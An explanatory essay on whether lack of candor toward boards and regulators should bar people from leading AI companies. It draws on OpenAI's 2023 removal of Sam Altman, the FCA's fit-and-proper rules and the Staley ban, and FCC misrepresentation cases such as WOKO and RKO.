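# Candor toward boards and regulators as a test of fitness to lead an AI company

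## Why boards and regulators depend on what chief executives tell them

A chief executive runs a company from day to day, but the board of directors appoints and can dismiss them. In industries such as banking and broadcasting, a government regulator also sets conditions on what the company may do and sometimes on who may run it. Both oversee the chief executive, but they also rely on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company.

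In some regulated industries, misleading an overseer can keep a person out of leadership, even if what they concealed would not have. Whether that standard should apply to the people who run AI companies became a practical question in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave a lack of candor as its reason.

### What a board can see

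The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes principles of corporate governance that set out a board's work: guiding strategy, monitoring management, overseeing how the company handles risk, and choosing and, when necessary, replacing the chief executive. Many directors are non-executive, or outside, directors, who hold no management job at the company. They usually have less access to information than its managers do.

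Outside directors have little time for board work. Sharpe (2013), in *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom*, cites a 2007 survey of large American companies in which the average director spent sixteen hours a month on board business, including reading and travel. The average board met in person eight times a year. Sharpe, a law professor, argues that outside directors rely almost exclusively on the chief executive for information about the company. Much of that information carries management's biases, some of them deliberate. Directors who lack the time or knowledge to digest a thick set of papers often accept the chief executive's interpretation. Adams and Ferreira, two finance scholars, quote a 2001 article in *The Economist* about a survey in which independent directors in Britain also depended largely on management for information.

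A board can miss problems even when nobody lies to it. Howard Schultz stepped down as chief executive of Starbucks in 2000 and stayed on as chairman. He later admitted that he had failed to notice the company's "strategic missteps" and "should have known more". If a chairman who had run the business could miss them, an outside director with sixteen hours a month is unlikely to catch them.

Sharpe thinks appointing more independent directors makes matters worse, because they start out knowing less about the company than insiders do. She would rather give boards channels the chief executive does not control, such as direct access to staff or an internal ombudsperson who gathers information for the directors. Few companies had done much of this when she wrote. Many had a lead director, an independent director who chairs the meetings executives do not attend. But in one survey she cites, only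 six of twenty-nine companies with a lead director let that person approve the information sent to the board.

"Almost exclusively" is probably too strong for a big listed company, which auditors, analysts and journalists also scrutinize. Sharpe accepts that outside gatekeepers matter, but adds that chief executives choose or influence many of them. The description fits a young private company better, because fewer outsiders scrutinize it. Harder monitoring also has limits. Some of the scholars Sharpe reviews argue that it encourages executives to treat oversight as a game and try to outwit the directors.

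### What a regulator can see

Regulators are further removed from a company than its board is. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) lists what a regulator must find out before it can write a sensible rule: how large a problem is, what causes it, what companies could do differently, and what would happen if the regulator made them do it. When Firestone tires began to blow out on American roads, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had to work out how far to blame heat, underinflation, the design or manufacture of the tires, or the vehicles that ran on them. Answering such questions requires facts about products and how they are made, and the manufacturer often has the best information.

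Companies readily give regulators favorable facts. They have reason to withhold unfavorable ones, which may lead to a costly rule, and if their competitors do the same, the regulator may not learn that there is anything to ask about. In a 1950 case that Coglianese and colleagues quote, the US Supreme Court said that a regulator must get its information from the people best able to give it, who are also "most interested in not doing so".

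A regulator can often inspect premises and demand documents, but a demand for documents works best when somebody already has reason to suspect what is in them. In AI, the information gap between regulators and developers is wide because developers often keep proprietary control over key information, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international assessment of the field.

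Because boards and regulators depend on chief executives for information, a misleading report damages oversight in a way that other failings do not. If a chief executive overspends, the board can see it in the accounts and act. If the chief executive also falsifies the accounts, the board loses its means of noticing the overspending and anything else the accounts would have shown. This does not mean that everyone who has ever misled a board is dangerous, but boards and regulators cannot treat misleading them as one fault among many, to be weighed against good results, because they may know of those results only from the same person.

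### What candor means

Sir David Dalton and Norman Williams reviewed the duty of candor in English health care for the British government. Their report, *Building a culture of candour* (2014), defines candor as "the quality of being open and honest". Candor toward an overseer means telling it the truth and also what it needs to know to do its job.

The second half of that definition separates candor from honesty in general. Suppose a chief executive tells the board that a new AI model has passed its safety test, but not that it failed the first four times. The statement is true, but the directors lack the fact that matters most in deciding whether to release the model. Honesty is also broader in that it covers what a person says to anybody. A chief executive who lies to friends about his golf is being dishonest, but he isn't withholding anything the board needs.

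Candor also differs from transparency to the public. A company can be candid without being transparent if it tells its regulator about a security flaw in its product the day it finds it, but keeps the flaw from everyone else until it has a repair. British public law distinguishes the two. Somers-Joce (2025) explains in *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour?* that the Freedom of Information Act exists alongside a separate duty of candor in judicial review, the procedure in which a court checks whether a public body has acted lawfully. A bill to add a wider duty of candor for public authorities and officials had reached the House of Lords by October 2026, according to UK Parliament records.

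Publicity can make companies less candid with their overseers. Coglianese and colleagues argue that regulators should keep some of their dealings with companies out of public view, because a company will tell an official more if the official does not have to publish what it says.

Candor is distinct from good judgment. A chief executive who honestly tells the board the odds, then stakes a year's budget on a product that nobody buys, has shown bad judgment but complete candor. A chief executive can also lack candor while showing good judgment, for example by negotiating a brilliant acquisition without telling the directors. Doctors and hospitals have had to think hard about this distinction because treatment always carries risk and even good hospitals make mistakes. Dalton and Williams accept that errors will happen but ask hospitals to tell the patient. Several witnesses told them that the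 handling of a complaint can destroy trust as much as the original error did, or more. The parallel with a board is loose, since a patient has no authority over a surgeon, but in both cases people can forgive a mistake and still refuse to rely on someone who hid it.

No one can report everything, and a director with four hundred pages to read before a meeting may be worse off than one with ten. Any duty of candor therefore needs a threshold. Lawyers use materiality, which means whether a fact matters enough to affect the overseer's decision. Dalton and Williams based their threshold on harm, recommending that the duty cover every case of "significant harm", from moderate injury to death and including prolonged psychological harm, but not harm classed as low. Boards have no such scale, and much of the difficulty in judging an executive's candor is deciding what the directors needed to know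 and when.

### Fitness for a role

A fit and proper test is a regulator's assessment of whether a person has the honesty, competence and soundness to hold a position that the law restricts to people who meet certain conditions. A regulator may apply the test before the person starts, and again if something later casts doubt on their fitness. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority applies one to senior people in finance, and the US Federal Communications Commission similarly examines the character of applicants for broadcasting licenses.

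Exclusion after such a test restricts a person more broadly than a fine or dismissal does. A fine punishes something a person did, and they may go back to work after paying it. Dismissal ends one job. The employer makes that decision, usually based on its own interests, and a rival may hire the person the next day. Exclusion applies at every company for as long as it lasts, because it rests on a judgment about the person and what they are likely to do in any post of that kind. It is like losing a driver's license, which bars a person from driving anyone's car, rather than paying a speeding fine.

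A regulator needs better grounds to bar someone from an industry than an employer needs to dismiss them, because a ban can end a career. The regulator should be able to say what the person did and show the evidence, whereas a board may dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in them, without proving anything.

Applied to AI, the idea would produce a candor bar, a rule under which anyone proven to have misled a board or regulator can be excluded from leading a company that builds the most capable AI models.

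### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a commercial company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise the billions of dollars that large AI systems cost. Returns for investors and employees were capped, at a hundred times the stake for the first round of investors, and both groups signed agreements that put OpenAI's Charter ahead of their financial interests (OpenAI, 2019). The Charter, which OpenAI still publishes, gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It also says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for another's benefit, but humanity cannot go to court to enforce one. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz,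 2024) points out that in law the directors' duties ran to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. Under either the Charter or the law, those duties did not run to investors. Microsoft had committed billions but could not tell OpenAI what to do (Fortune, 2023), and OpenAI (2024) later complained that the structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission. OpenAI changed the structure in October 2025, and the commercial arm is now a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, whose directors the nonprofit appoints (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

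A board charged with serving humanity, as the 2023 board was, depends on its chief executive even more than most boards do. Directors who serve investors can use profits and the share price as a rough outside measure of the chief executive's performance. There is no comparable measure of whether an AI company is serving humanity. To judge that, directors have to know what the company is building, how it tests its systems and what it has promised to others, and they learn most of this from the people they are supposed to supervise.

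On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board announced that Altman was leaving. It had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its ability to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement gave no example. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent members who held no equity in the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The directors seemed worried that they were less and less able to supervise the chief executive, according to Aprill and colleagues, who argue that, if so, removing him was a responsible use of the board's powers.

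Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and he returned before the end of the month. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. In the messages announcing the return, Altman thanked the departing directors and did not address the charge against him, while Bret Taylor, the new chair, promised an independent review of what had happened. No court or tribunal had tested the board's accusation, and most of the directors who made it had since lost their seats.

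"Not consistently candid" could describe a series of lies, a habit of leaving things out, or a busy executive who told his directors things late, and these would carry different weight in any fit and proper test. The phrase also left open whether such conduct should count against a person's fitness to lead an AI company, and who could decide that. A board can decide only for its own company, and OpenAI's board could not make its decision last even there. A regulator could decide for a whole industry, but in November 2023 no American regulator had the job of deciding who was fit to run an AI company.

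## The duty of openness in British financial regulation

In British finance, regulators decide who is fit to run a company. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how banks, insurers, investment managers and financial advisers behave. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks, insurers and major investment firms are financially sound. Nobody can become chief executive of a British bank without the regulators' approval, and the FCA can later ban a person it no longer considers fit.

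The FCA needs information to do either. It can demand documents, require a report from an outside expert, appoint investigators and apply for a warrant to enter premises. In *SUP 2.1 Application and purpose*, a chapter of its rulebook, the FCA says it looks first to "an open and cooperative relationship" with firms and uses its legal powers when that will not get results. The rules on openness therefore help it obtain much of the information it would otherwise have to compel firms to provide.

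### Rules for firms and for the people who run them

The FCA's *PRIN 2.1 The Principles* sets out twelve short Principles for firms. Principle 11 requires a firm to deal with its regulators in an open and cooperative way, and to disclose "appropriately" to the FCA anything about itself of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice. A bank that answers every question truthfully can still breach the second requirement by failing to disclose a problem the FCA never thought to ask about. The disclosure duty partly addresses the difficulty Coglianese and colleagues described, that a regulator may not learn there is anything to ask about.

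Principle 11 applies to firms, while individuals are subject to separate conduct rules, which the FCA's *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules* explains with examples. Individual Conduct Rule 3 requires staff to be open and cooperative with the FCA, the PRA and other regulators, including some overseas ones. An employee who notices something wrong need not go to the regulator directly unless reporting is part of their job. But anyone who tries to influence a decision not to report becomes responsible for that decision, so an executive who pressures the compliance department to keep quiet cannot later claim that reporting was that department's job.

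Someone who refuses to answer a regulator's question needs a good reason. The FCA's examples are legal privilege, the right to avoid self-incrimination, a court order and a conflicting legal obligation.

Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 also requires senior managers to disclose appropriately any information of which the FCA or the PRA would reasonably expect notice, even if nobody has asked for it. The Upper Tribunal, the court that rehears contested FCA decisions, explained in *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) that this standard is objective. Among other things, the FCA considers whether the manager could reasonably have assumed that the information would matter to the regulator, and whether they looked into it properly before deciding to stay silent. A manager who made inquiries and reached a sensible view that something was not worth reporting has a good defence,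 even if that view turns out to be wrong.

The broadest rule is Individual Conduct Rule 1, which requires staff to act with integrity. The FCA's first example of a breach is misleading others "by act or omission", including clients, the FCA, the PRA, the person's own firm and its auditors. An executive who misleads the board may therefore have to answer to the regulator as well as to the directors. Another example is an executive who has not lied, but knows that the firm or the FCA has misunderstood something material and, without reasonable cause, does not correct it. Rule 2, which requires skill and care, covers what directors report to the board and the papers they prepare for it, so careless reporting can also be a breach.

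### How the FCA weighs fitness

A breach of these rules is relevant to the fit and proper test. The FCA revised its guidance on the test with effect from September 1, 2026. The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* lists matters to consider when judging a person's character (FIT 2.1.3G). Item 13 is whether the person has in the past been "candid and truthful in all their dealings with any regulatory body". The wording has no cutoff date, and "any regulatory body" includes regulators outside finance.

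Item 13 does not mention boards, so a board's complaint is more likely to be considered under item 11, which covers dismissal from a job, a position of trust or a fiduciary appointment. Item 11A covers people who resigned when asked to. Whether such a resignation matters depends on the circumstances, for example whether they cast doubt on the person's honesty. Boards can dismiss someone without proof, so a dismissal is better treated as a reason for the FCA to find out what happened than as a sign of unfitness in itself.

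The "G" in FIT 2.1.3G stands for guidance, and nothing on the list, not even a criminal conviction, automatically bars a candidate. The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* takes the same approach to breaches of the conduct rules, including the integrity rule. The assessor considers how serious the breach was, whether the person knew they were breaking a rule, how long ago it happened, whether it was part of a pattern, and how relevant it is to the job. Seniority can make a breach worse. Remorse and insight count in the person's favor, which is awkward for anyone who denies the charge, since they can hardly show remorse for something they say they did not do.

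The FCA regards dishonesty as always relevant to whether people are fit to work in finance, wherever it happened, though much else that they do in private has no bearing on their fitness.

The case of Jon Frensham, a financial adviser, shows how much openness can matter. In 2017 a court convicted him of attempting to meet a child following sexual grooming, and the FCA later banned him. In 2021 the Upper Tribunal was not persuaded that the conviction alone justified the ban, but upheld it because Frensham had also failed to be open with the FCA, including about his arrest. His silence bore directly on whether the FCA could rely on him as an adviser, even though most people would think the crime far worse. A conviction might count for more today, because under the current guidance a prison sentence, even a suspended one, is likely to make misconduct in private life serious enough to affect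 fitness.

The FCA can also hold a person's answers to its own questions against them. In the Saranac case, it refused to approve a chief executive because of what he had said in earlier interviews with it. That was the FCA's assessment, which a candidate can challenge in the Upper Tribunal. In *Staley*, the Upper Tribunal accepted that misleading the FCA in an interview could, in an appropriate case, be enough to make a person unfit and justify a ban. It did not decide whether Staley had misled the FCA in this way, because the case against him was strong enough without it.

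### The Barclays letter

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. He had spent most of his career at JPMorgan, where he ran the private bank, and Jeffrey Epstein was one of its clients. In July 2019 the US authorities arrested Epstein, a convicted sex offender, on sex-trafficking charges, and newspapers wrote about his connection with Staley. On August 15 an FCA director, Jonathan Davidson, telephoned Barclays' chairman, Nigel Higgins, to ask for assurance about the connection. The two men later remembered the call differently, and the Upper Tribunal criticized the FCA for not keeping an adequate record of it.

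Barclays replied by letter on October 8, 2019. The case depended on two statements in the letter. The first was that Staley had confirmed that he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein, and the second was that their last contact came "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". Robert Hoyt, the bank's general counsel, drafted the letter and Higgins signed it, but only Staley had first-hand knowledge of the relationship. Hoyt emailed Staley the draft to make sure he felt the language was "fair and accurate", and told him by phone the next day that he had to decide that for himself. Staley said it was fine and asked only for a change to the tense of a verb elsewhere in the letter.

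The FCA accepted the letter without further inquiry. The following month JPMorgan told it about documents that had turned up in American investigations, and the FCA used its powers to obtain the emails between Staley and Epstein. They had exchanged more than 1,200 between 2008 and 2012. In 2009 Staley wrote to Epstein from Epstein's ranch that he deeply appreciated their friendship and had "few so profound". In 2012 he called Epstein "my most cherished friend". Staley accepted in an American deposition that he had visited Epstein's New York house about forty times between July 2009 and the end of 2012.

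The emails also contradicted the second statement. During 2015 Staley kept Epstein informed as Barclays considered him for the top job. In October he told Epstein that the nominating committee had approved him and that the full board would vote that Friday. By Staley's account, they last spoke on or around October 29, the day after Barclays announced his appointment and about a month before he started work. The FCA (2025) adds in its summary of the case that the two remained in indirect contact through Staley's daughter in 2016 and 2017.

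The case concerned what Staley had allowed Barclays to tell the FCA. The FCA never alleged that he took part in Epstein's crimes or knew about them, and the Upper Tribunal made no finding on either point. Neither body decided whether the friendship alone would have made him unfit to run a bank. The tribunal found that an accurate letter would probably have led the FCA to ask more questions, and possibly to open an investigation. That was enough to make the two statements material, although nobody can know how an investigation in 2019 would have ended.

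Staley denied misleading anyone. He said the letter answered only whether he or the bank had known of or been involved in Epstein's crimes. He said that he and Epstein had been close professionally, but that he did not count Epstein among his few personal friends. He said he had understood "contact" to mean meetings in person, the last of which was in April 2015. He also pointed out that he had not written the letter, and that the bank's lawyer had told him it should meet the FCA's needs.

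Parts of this had some force. The Upper Tribunal accepted that April could be "well before" December if only meetings mattered. It heard evidence that Staley wrote warmly to many business associates, though it found nothing in those emails to match the ones to Epstein. It also preferred Higgins's account of the telephone calls to that of the FCA's director. But the letter said that the relationship was not close, without limiting the claim to personal closeness. Under cross-examination, Staley accepted that he had had a close professional relationship with Epstein and that contact includes emails and telephone calls. The lawyer's reassurance did not help Staley because Hoyt had based it on Staley's own account, which had consistently played the relationship down.

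Barclays' chairman and its top lawyer both tried to give the regulator an accurate answer, but they failed because they got their information from the person they were asking about.

### Recklessness without dishonesty

The FCA accused Staley of recklessness over the letter. Recklessness is easier to prove than dishonesty. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a risk that is unreasonable in the circumstances as they know or believe them to be. In *Batra v Financial Conduct Authority* (2014), the Upper Tribunal explained that someone can lack integrity without being dishonest, for example by being reckless about whether a statement is true when others may rely on it. The tribunal followed *Batra* in *Staley*.

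In *Staley* the tribunal applied the test in three steps. It first found that Staley knew both statements were inaccurate. It then asked whether he was aware that they might mislead the FCA. He said he was not, so the tribunal had to infer his state of mind. It considered what an experienced chief executive would have realized on reading a letter to his regulator about himself, and concluded that the risk must have been obvious to Staley. He also had a motive, because a full account would probably have led to an investigation and endangered his career at Barclays, and he had no reason to think that the emails would come out. The third step was to decide whether taking the risk was unreasonable. His lawyer had already conceded that it was, if Staley knew about the risk.

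The FCA therefore did not have to prove that he intended to deceive it, whereas the US Federal Communications Commission must find intent to deceive before it can conclude that someone has lacked candor. The gap between the two standards was narrow in *Staley*, because approving a statement despite knowing that it is wrong and that the regulator will rely on it is close to lying. The FCA's lower standard would matter more if an executive only suspected that a statement was wrong and sent it without checking.

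Even carelessness can breach the duty of openness, without calling a person's integrity into question. The Upper Tribunal rejected an argument that the allegations of all three breaches had to succeed or fail together. If it had found that Staley was unaware of the risk, it could still have decided that he breached Rule 3 or Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, for example by failing to take reasonable care over the statements.

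### The ban and the fine

The Upper Tribunal decides the amount of a contested fine itself, but when someone contests a ban, it considers only whether the FCA could reasonably have imposed it. It decided unanimously that Staley's ban met this test. Barclays was one of the country's most important financial institutions, and his conduct could have damaged confidence in the financial system. He had shown no remorse, and he should have known to be careful because the FCA and the PRA had already fined him £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter.

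The tribunal accepted that he appeared to have performed very well as chief executive of the bank, and that there was no evidence that he had lacked integrity at any other time in a career of more than forty years. It still found against him over a single letter, holding that his achievements did not make the misconduct less serious.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), dated July 23, indefinitely bars Staley from any senior management or significant influence function connected with regulated financial activities. The ban does not stop him from running a company outside regulated finance or taking a more junior job within it. The legal purpose of such an order is to protect the public, although the tribunal acknowledged that it would end his long-standing career.

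The Upper Tribunal reduced Staley's fine from £1,812,800 to £1,107,306.92 because of a change in his income, not the seriousness of what he did. The FCA bases fines on a person's income from the job, and it had counted deferred shares that Staley expected to receive but Barclays later withheld. The Tribunal excluded the shares, which gave £1,006,642.65, and then added 10 percent for his earlier disciplinary record, as the FCA had done.

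Almost six years passed between the letter and the ban. Staley was still running Barclays for the first two, until he resigned in the autumn of 2021, after the FCA had sent him its preliminary conclusions. A ban that comes this late does little to protect the company where the misconduct happened and mostly protects whichever company might have hired the executive next.

### Cases the regulators lost

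The FCA does not always persuade the tribunal that someone lacks integrity. Stuart Forsyth had been chief executive of a small Scottish marine insurer. The FCA and the PRA accused him of acting without integrity, mainly over pay that went to his wife, and decided to fine and ban him. In 2021 the Upper Tribunal rejected their findings on his integrity. According to Compliance Monitor's *Tribunal rebuffs Jes Staley's challenge against ban but grants fine reduction*, the judge, Timothy Herrington, found that the investigation had "fallen well below" the standards expected. Herrington also presided in *Staley*, and the article interprets that decision as a sign that relations between the tribunal and the FCA had recovered.

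A 2023 case concerned three people at Julius Baer International, part of a Swiss private bank. One Essex Court's *Thomas Seiler, Louise Whitestone and Gustavo Raitzin v. Financial Conduct Authority* reports that the FCA accused them of recklessly disregarding a risk, of which they "were or should have been aware", that two other men were misappropriating money from the Yukos oil group. The FCA argued that a person could be reckless if a reasonable person in the same position would have seen the risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains that the tribunal rejected this argument, held that recklessness depended on the individual's own knowledge, and found that none of the three had acted recklessly or without integrity.

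An executive who honestly misses a risk, perhaps through inexperience or poor training, does not lack integrity, even if others would have spotted it. When an executive claims not to have seen a risk, the tribunal may consider how obvious it was in deciding whether to believe them. It reached its finding about Staley this way two years later. But it has to conclude that the person did see the risk. That inference was fairly easy in Staley's case because he knew the true facts. It would be much harder to draw against a chief executive who passed on a subordinate's mistaken report.

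Someone cleared of lacking integrity may still fail the fit and proper test on competence, which is a separate part of it. A&O Shearman's *UK Upper Tribunal overrules FCA finding that bank employees lacked integrity* notes that the tribunal found failings of competence in all three people, to varying degrees. The tribunal did not rule out a ban on that ground and sent the question back to the FCA. Mishcon de Reya stresses that the tribunal also gave the FCA eight matters to consider, all of which weighed against a ban.

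### The elements of the duty

The rules differ in whom they bind and how much fault they require.

| Rule | Who must speak | About what | State of mind for a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 11 | The firm | Anything about the firm of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice | Objective: what the FCA would reasonably expect | Action against the firm |
| Individual Conduct Rule 3 | Staff whom a regulator questions, or who are responsible for reporting | What the regulator asks for, unless there is a good reason for silence | Lack of reasonable care can be enough | A fine; counts toward unfitness |
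| Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 | Senior managers, even if nobody asks | Information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice | Lack of reasonable care can be enough | A fine; counts toward unfitness |
| Individual Conduct Rule 1 | Staff at every level | Matters on which silence or a false statement would mislead a regulator, a client, the firm or its auditors | Dishonesty, or recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk | A fine; counts heavily toward unfitness |

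If a person contests an alleged breach, the FCA must prove that it more likely than not occurred, which is the ordinary civil standard. To ban the person, the FCA must also conclude that they are not fit and proper, weighing the breach against the rest of their record.

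## Misrepresentation and lack of candor before the FCC

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses tens of thousands of radio and television stations, far too many for its staff to check who really owns each one, who chooses its programs and who pays its bills. Applicants and station owners supply most of those facts themselves on forms.

American courts have called the FCC's licensing system "largely self-policing". A false form can go undetected for years until a rival or another agency discovers the truth, so the FCC treats truthfulness as a qualification for holding a license, along with finances and technical competence. The Communications Act of 1934 allows it to ask about an applicant's character. Under a policy dating from 1986, the FCC focuses on truthfulness and reliability and asks whether the applicant is likely to be forthright in future dealings, since a lie on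 one form gives it reason to doubt the others.

### What the FCC counts as deception

The FCC's main rule on the subject, 47 CFR 1.17, has two parts, which the agency explained in the Federal Register (2003). The first prohibits intentional deception, written or spoken, whether through false statements about material facts or omissions that make a statement misleading. The second covers only written statements and does not require intent. A station breaks it by filing something false or misleading without a reasonable basis for believing it accurate, so people have to check the facts before they sign. The wording was the same in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Truthful and accurate statements to the Commission*.

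The rule covers anyone who holds or applies for an FCC license, as well as people under investigation. It exempts lawyers and engineers who file on a client's behalf. It also does not apply to most proceedings in which the FCC writes general rules, because the agency wanted people to argue freely about policy without side disputes over whether their statements were true.

The FCC's *Hearing Designation Order* (2026) defines misrepresentation as a false statement of fact made with intent to deceive the agency. Lack of candor is concealment, evasion or any other failure to be fully informative, with the same intent. These two findings endanger a license the most. A careless filing can break the rule without amounting to either, because both require intent. People seldom admit that they meant to deceive, but the FCC may infer it if the person knew that a statement was false or had a motive to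 deceive, much as the Upper Tribunal inferred that Staley had seen the risk in his bank's letter.

The order concerns three radio stations in El Paso, Texas, whose owner applied in 2023 to sell them to her cousin, a Mexican citizen, for $10,000. American law limits foreign ownership of stations, so the sale needed special approval. The application did not disclose that a company owned by the cousin and her sisters was already supplying the stations' programs and selling their advertising. It also omitted the contracts behind a debt of about $2.45 million that the stations' parent company owed the cousin. When FCC staff asked about the programming, the stations' side first said that it had begun in November 2021. After the staff pointed out that the programming company did not seem to exist until August 2022, the stations' side changed the date to December 2022 and said the earlier one was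 a typographical error. The staff suspect that the cousin had been running the stations without permission.

The owner replied that she had kept control of the stations throughout, and that the parties had not known the programming agreement had to be in writing. They blamed other errors on a language barrier and an inexperienced lawyer. The FCC staff did not find these excuses credible, and thought the two women had clearly not been fully forthcoming. But the order left the question of whether the women had meant to deceive anyone to an administrative law judge, to whom the FCC's Enforcement Bureau would have to prove intent.

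### Deception about facts that did not matter

The idea that a company can lose its license over a pointless lie comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. WOKO, Inc.* (1946). WOKO ran a radio station in Albany, New York. For about twelve years it hid from the FCC and its predecessor, the Federal Radio Commission, that a CBS vice president named Pickard and his family held 24 percent of its shares. Pickard had got the shares by promising to help the station join CBS and to supply free engineers and a grand piano. The company said other people owned the shares, and its general manager gave false testimony about them at several hearings.

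Pickard, a former member of the Federal Radio Commission, was mainly worried that his colleagues at CBS would find out his secret. The broadcasters' association NAB (1946) reported that he told the man who agreed to keep the secret that there was no need to tell the regulator either, because it only wanted to know whether any shareholders were foreigners.

The FCC refused to renew WOKO's license. An appeals court overturned the refusal, partly because the FCC had not found that the hidden shareholding was material or had influenced any of its decisions. The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that "the fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed." A useless lie can reveal a willingness to deceive just as well as a useful one. The Court also pointed out that the FCC could have rejected WOKO's application if the company had openly refused to name its shareholders, so a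 company should not end up better off for giving a false answer instead.

WOKO had other points in its favor. Holders of just over half the stock had apparently known nothing about the deception, the station provided a decent service, and the FCC had been more lenient with other companies that did much the same. WOKO had also offered a reorganization in which, as NAB reported, every officer and director who had served would resign. The Supreme Court called it a hard case but left the FCC to decide how much these points should count. It also held that refusing a license because of a false application is not a punishment, even though it may hurt.

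*WOKO* therefore allows, but does not require, the FCC to refuse a license for deception. The Supreme Court accepted that the FCC might have been justified in renewing the license if the station had served the public well enough.

The decision does not fit easily with rule 1.17, which covers only material facts, because nobody had shown that Pickard's stake would have changed the FCC's mind. But a case like WOKO's would probably break the rule today. The stake was the correct answer to a question on the FCC's forms. The agency said in 2003 that it wanted to leave out facts that were insignificant or extraneous to the issues before it, and the identity of a station's owners is hardly either. In the El Paso order, the FCC also still claims the power to treat "even the most insignificant misrepresentation as disqualifying".

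### What RKO did not tell the FCC

Pickard's secret involved outright lies. RKO General lost a television license mainly for what it left out.

General Tire & Rubber owned RKO, which had stations in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. When a license came up for renewal, other companies could compete for it, and several wanted the Boston license. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, was looking into General Tire's payments abroad. That December one of the rivals, Community Broadcasting, asked the FCC to reopen the Boston case. It alleged that General Tire had bribed foreign officials and kept secret accounts, and that General Tire and RKO had concealed this. RKO asked for more time to consult people who might know the facts. In January 1976 it replied that there was "no factual or legal foundation" for the charges.

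General Tire had first responded to the SEC's inquiry eight months earlier. In February the SEC opened a formal investigation, and General Tire told its shareholders about the SEC's preliminary findings. RKO did not tell the FCC about the investigation or the findings until May, when General Tire settled with the SEC. RKO also disclosed then that General Tire's internal investigation had confirmed many of the SEC's concerns, but it never corrected its January reply. In July 1977 General Tire published a report that the settlement required, admitting all the practices that Community had alleged.

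In 1980 the FCC refused to renew RKO's Boston license, and it refused the other two because it had earlier made them depend on the outcome in Boston. Writing for a federal appeals court in *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Mikva (1981) rejected most of the FCC's reasons but upheld the loss of the Boston license solely because of RKO's lack of candor.

RKO argued that its January reply was technically correct because it had claimed only that Community had not proved its case, and the FCC conceded that this might be so. Mikva thought the issue was "not so much what RKO said as what it had failed to say". A defendant in court can make the other side prove its case, but a license applicant has to give the agency the facts it needs. Section 1.65 of the FCC's rules required applicants to report within thirty days any substantial change in a matter that might affect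 the decision.

RKO also argued that nobody had been misled, because newspapers had reported the investigation and Community had already sent the FCC General Tire's annual filing. Mikva replied that RKO could not rely on a rival's disclosures as evidence of its own candor, and cited *WOKO* on deceptions that serve no purpose. RKO's lawyers had advised it not to mention the investigation, but that did not help its case. RKO had made so many filings that Mikva did not believe the lawyers had run the whole strategy without the executives.

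Mikva agreed with the FCC that General Tire's misconduct outside broadcasting, which RKO had kept quiet about, did not by itself disqualify RKO from holding the license. Nothing in the record showed that RKO's own officers had taken part in the misconduct or known of it before the investigations revealed it.

### Why the finding of false financial reports failed

The FCC had also accused RKO of knowingly filing false financial reports. RKO's stations sometimes exchanged advertising time for goods and services, and the 1977 report admitted that their records of these exchanges were incomplete. RKO's controller had been trying to improve the records since 1972. The FCC inferred from this that he knew the reports he certified were inaccurate.

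The inference was plausible, but RKO had denied it in sworn statements, which the FCC dismissed as "not credible" without hearing any witnesses. Mikva found this unlawful. Everyone agreed that the reports were inaccurate, but the case depended on whether RKO had known this, which the agency could not decide without a hearing at which the people concerned could testify. Mikva also wondered why RKO would have lied, since such exchanges made up less than five percent of stations' revenue and had no effect on profits. The FCC itself had admitted that its form was so badly designed that the data were unreliable.

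RKO's best argument on appeal was that it had not had a formal hearing on candor. Mikva accepted the lack of a hearing because the FCC could see the omissions for itself by comparing RKO's filings with what General Tire later admitted. He compared this to contempt of court, which judges may punish on the spot if it happens in front of them. RKO had also told the FCC in 1977 that the agency could decide the case without another hearing.

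He meant this to be a rare exception. The FCC could do the same again only if the misconduct took place in front of the agency and was too blatant to deny. The company would also have to know what it was accused of and have a chance to answer.

Part of the decision no longer matches the FCC's definition, which now requires intent. Mikva wrote that the agency did not have to show that RKO's officials knew of General Tire's offenses in early 1976, or that they willfully intended to misrepresent the facts. It made no difference to him whether RKO was protecting its parent company or the parent had hidden the offenses from RKO. The FCC might well be able to prove intent, because Mikva thought that RKO had "clearly decided to stonewall" and had ample motive. General Tire was resisting the SEC at the time, and RKO could hardly volunteer the same damaging evidence to another agency. But given what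 he wrote about the financial reports, the FCC would probably need a hearing to prove it.

### Why Boston did not decide Los Angeles and New York

The FCC had made the other two renewals conditional on the Boston renewal before anyone raised the question of candor. The Los Angeles renewal depended only on RKO's reciprocal trading, General Tire's practice of buying from suppliers in the expectation that they would advertise on RKO's stations. Mikva rejected the trading as a reason to disqualify RKO anywhere, because the FCC had judged conduct from the early 1960s by a standard it adopted later. In 1973 the agency had held that much the same conduct was not disqualifying.

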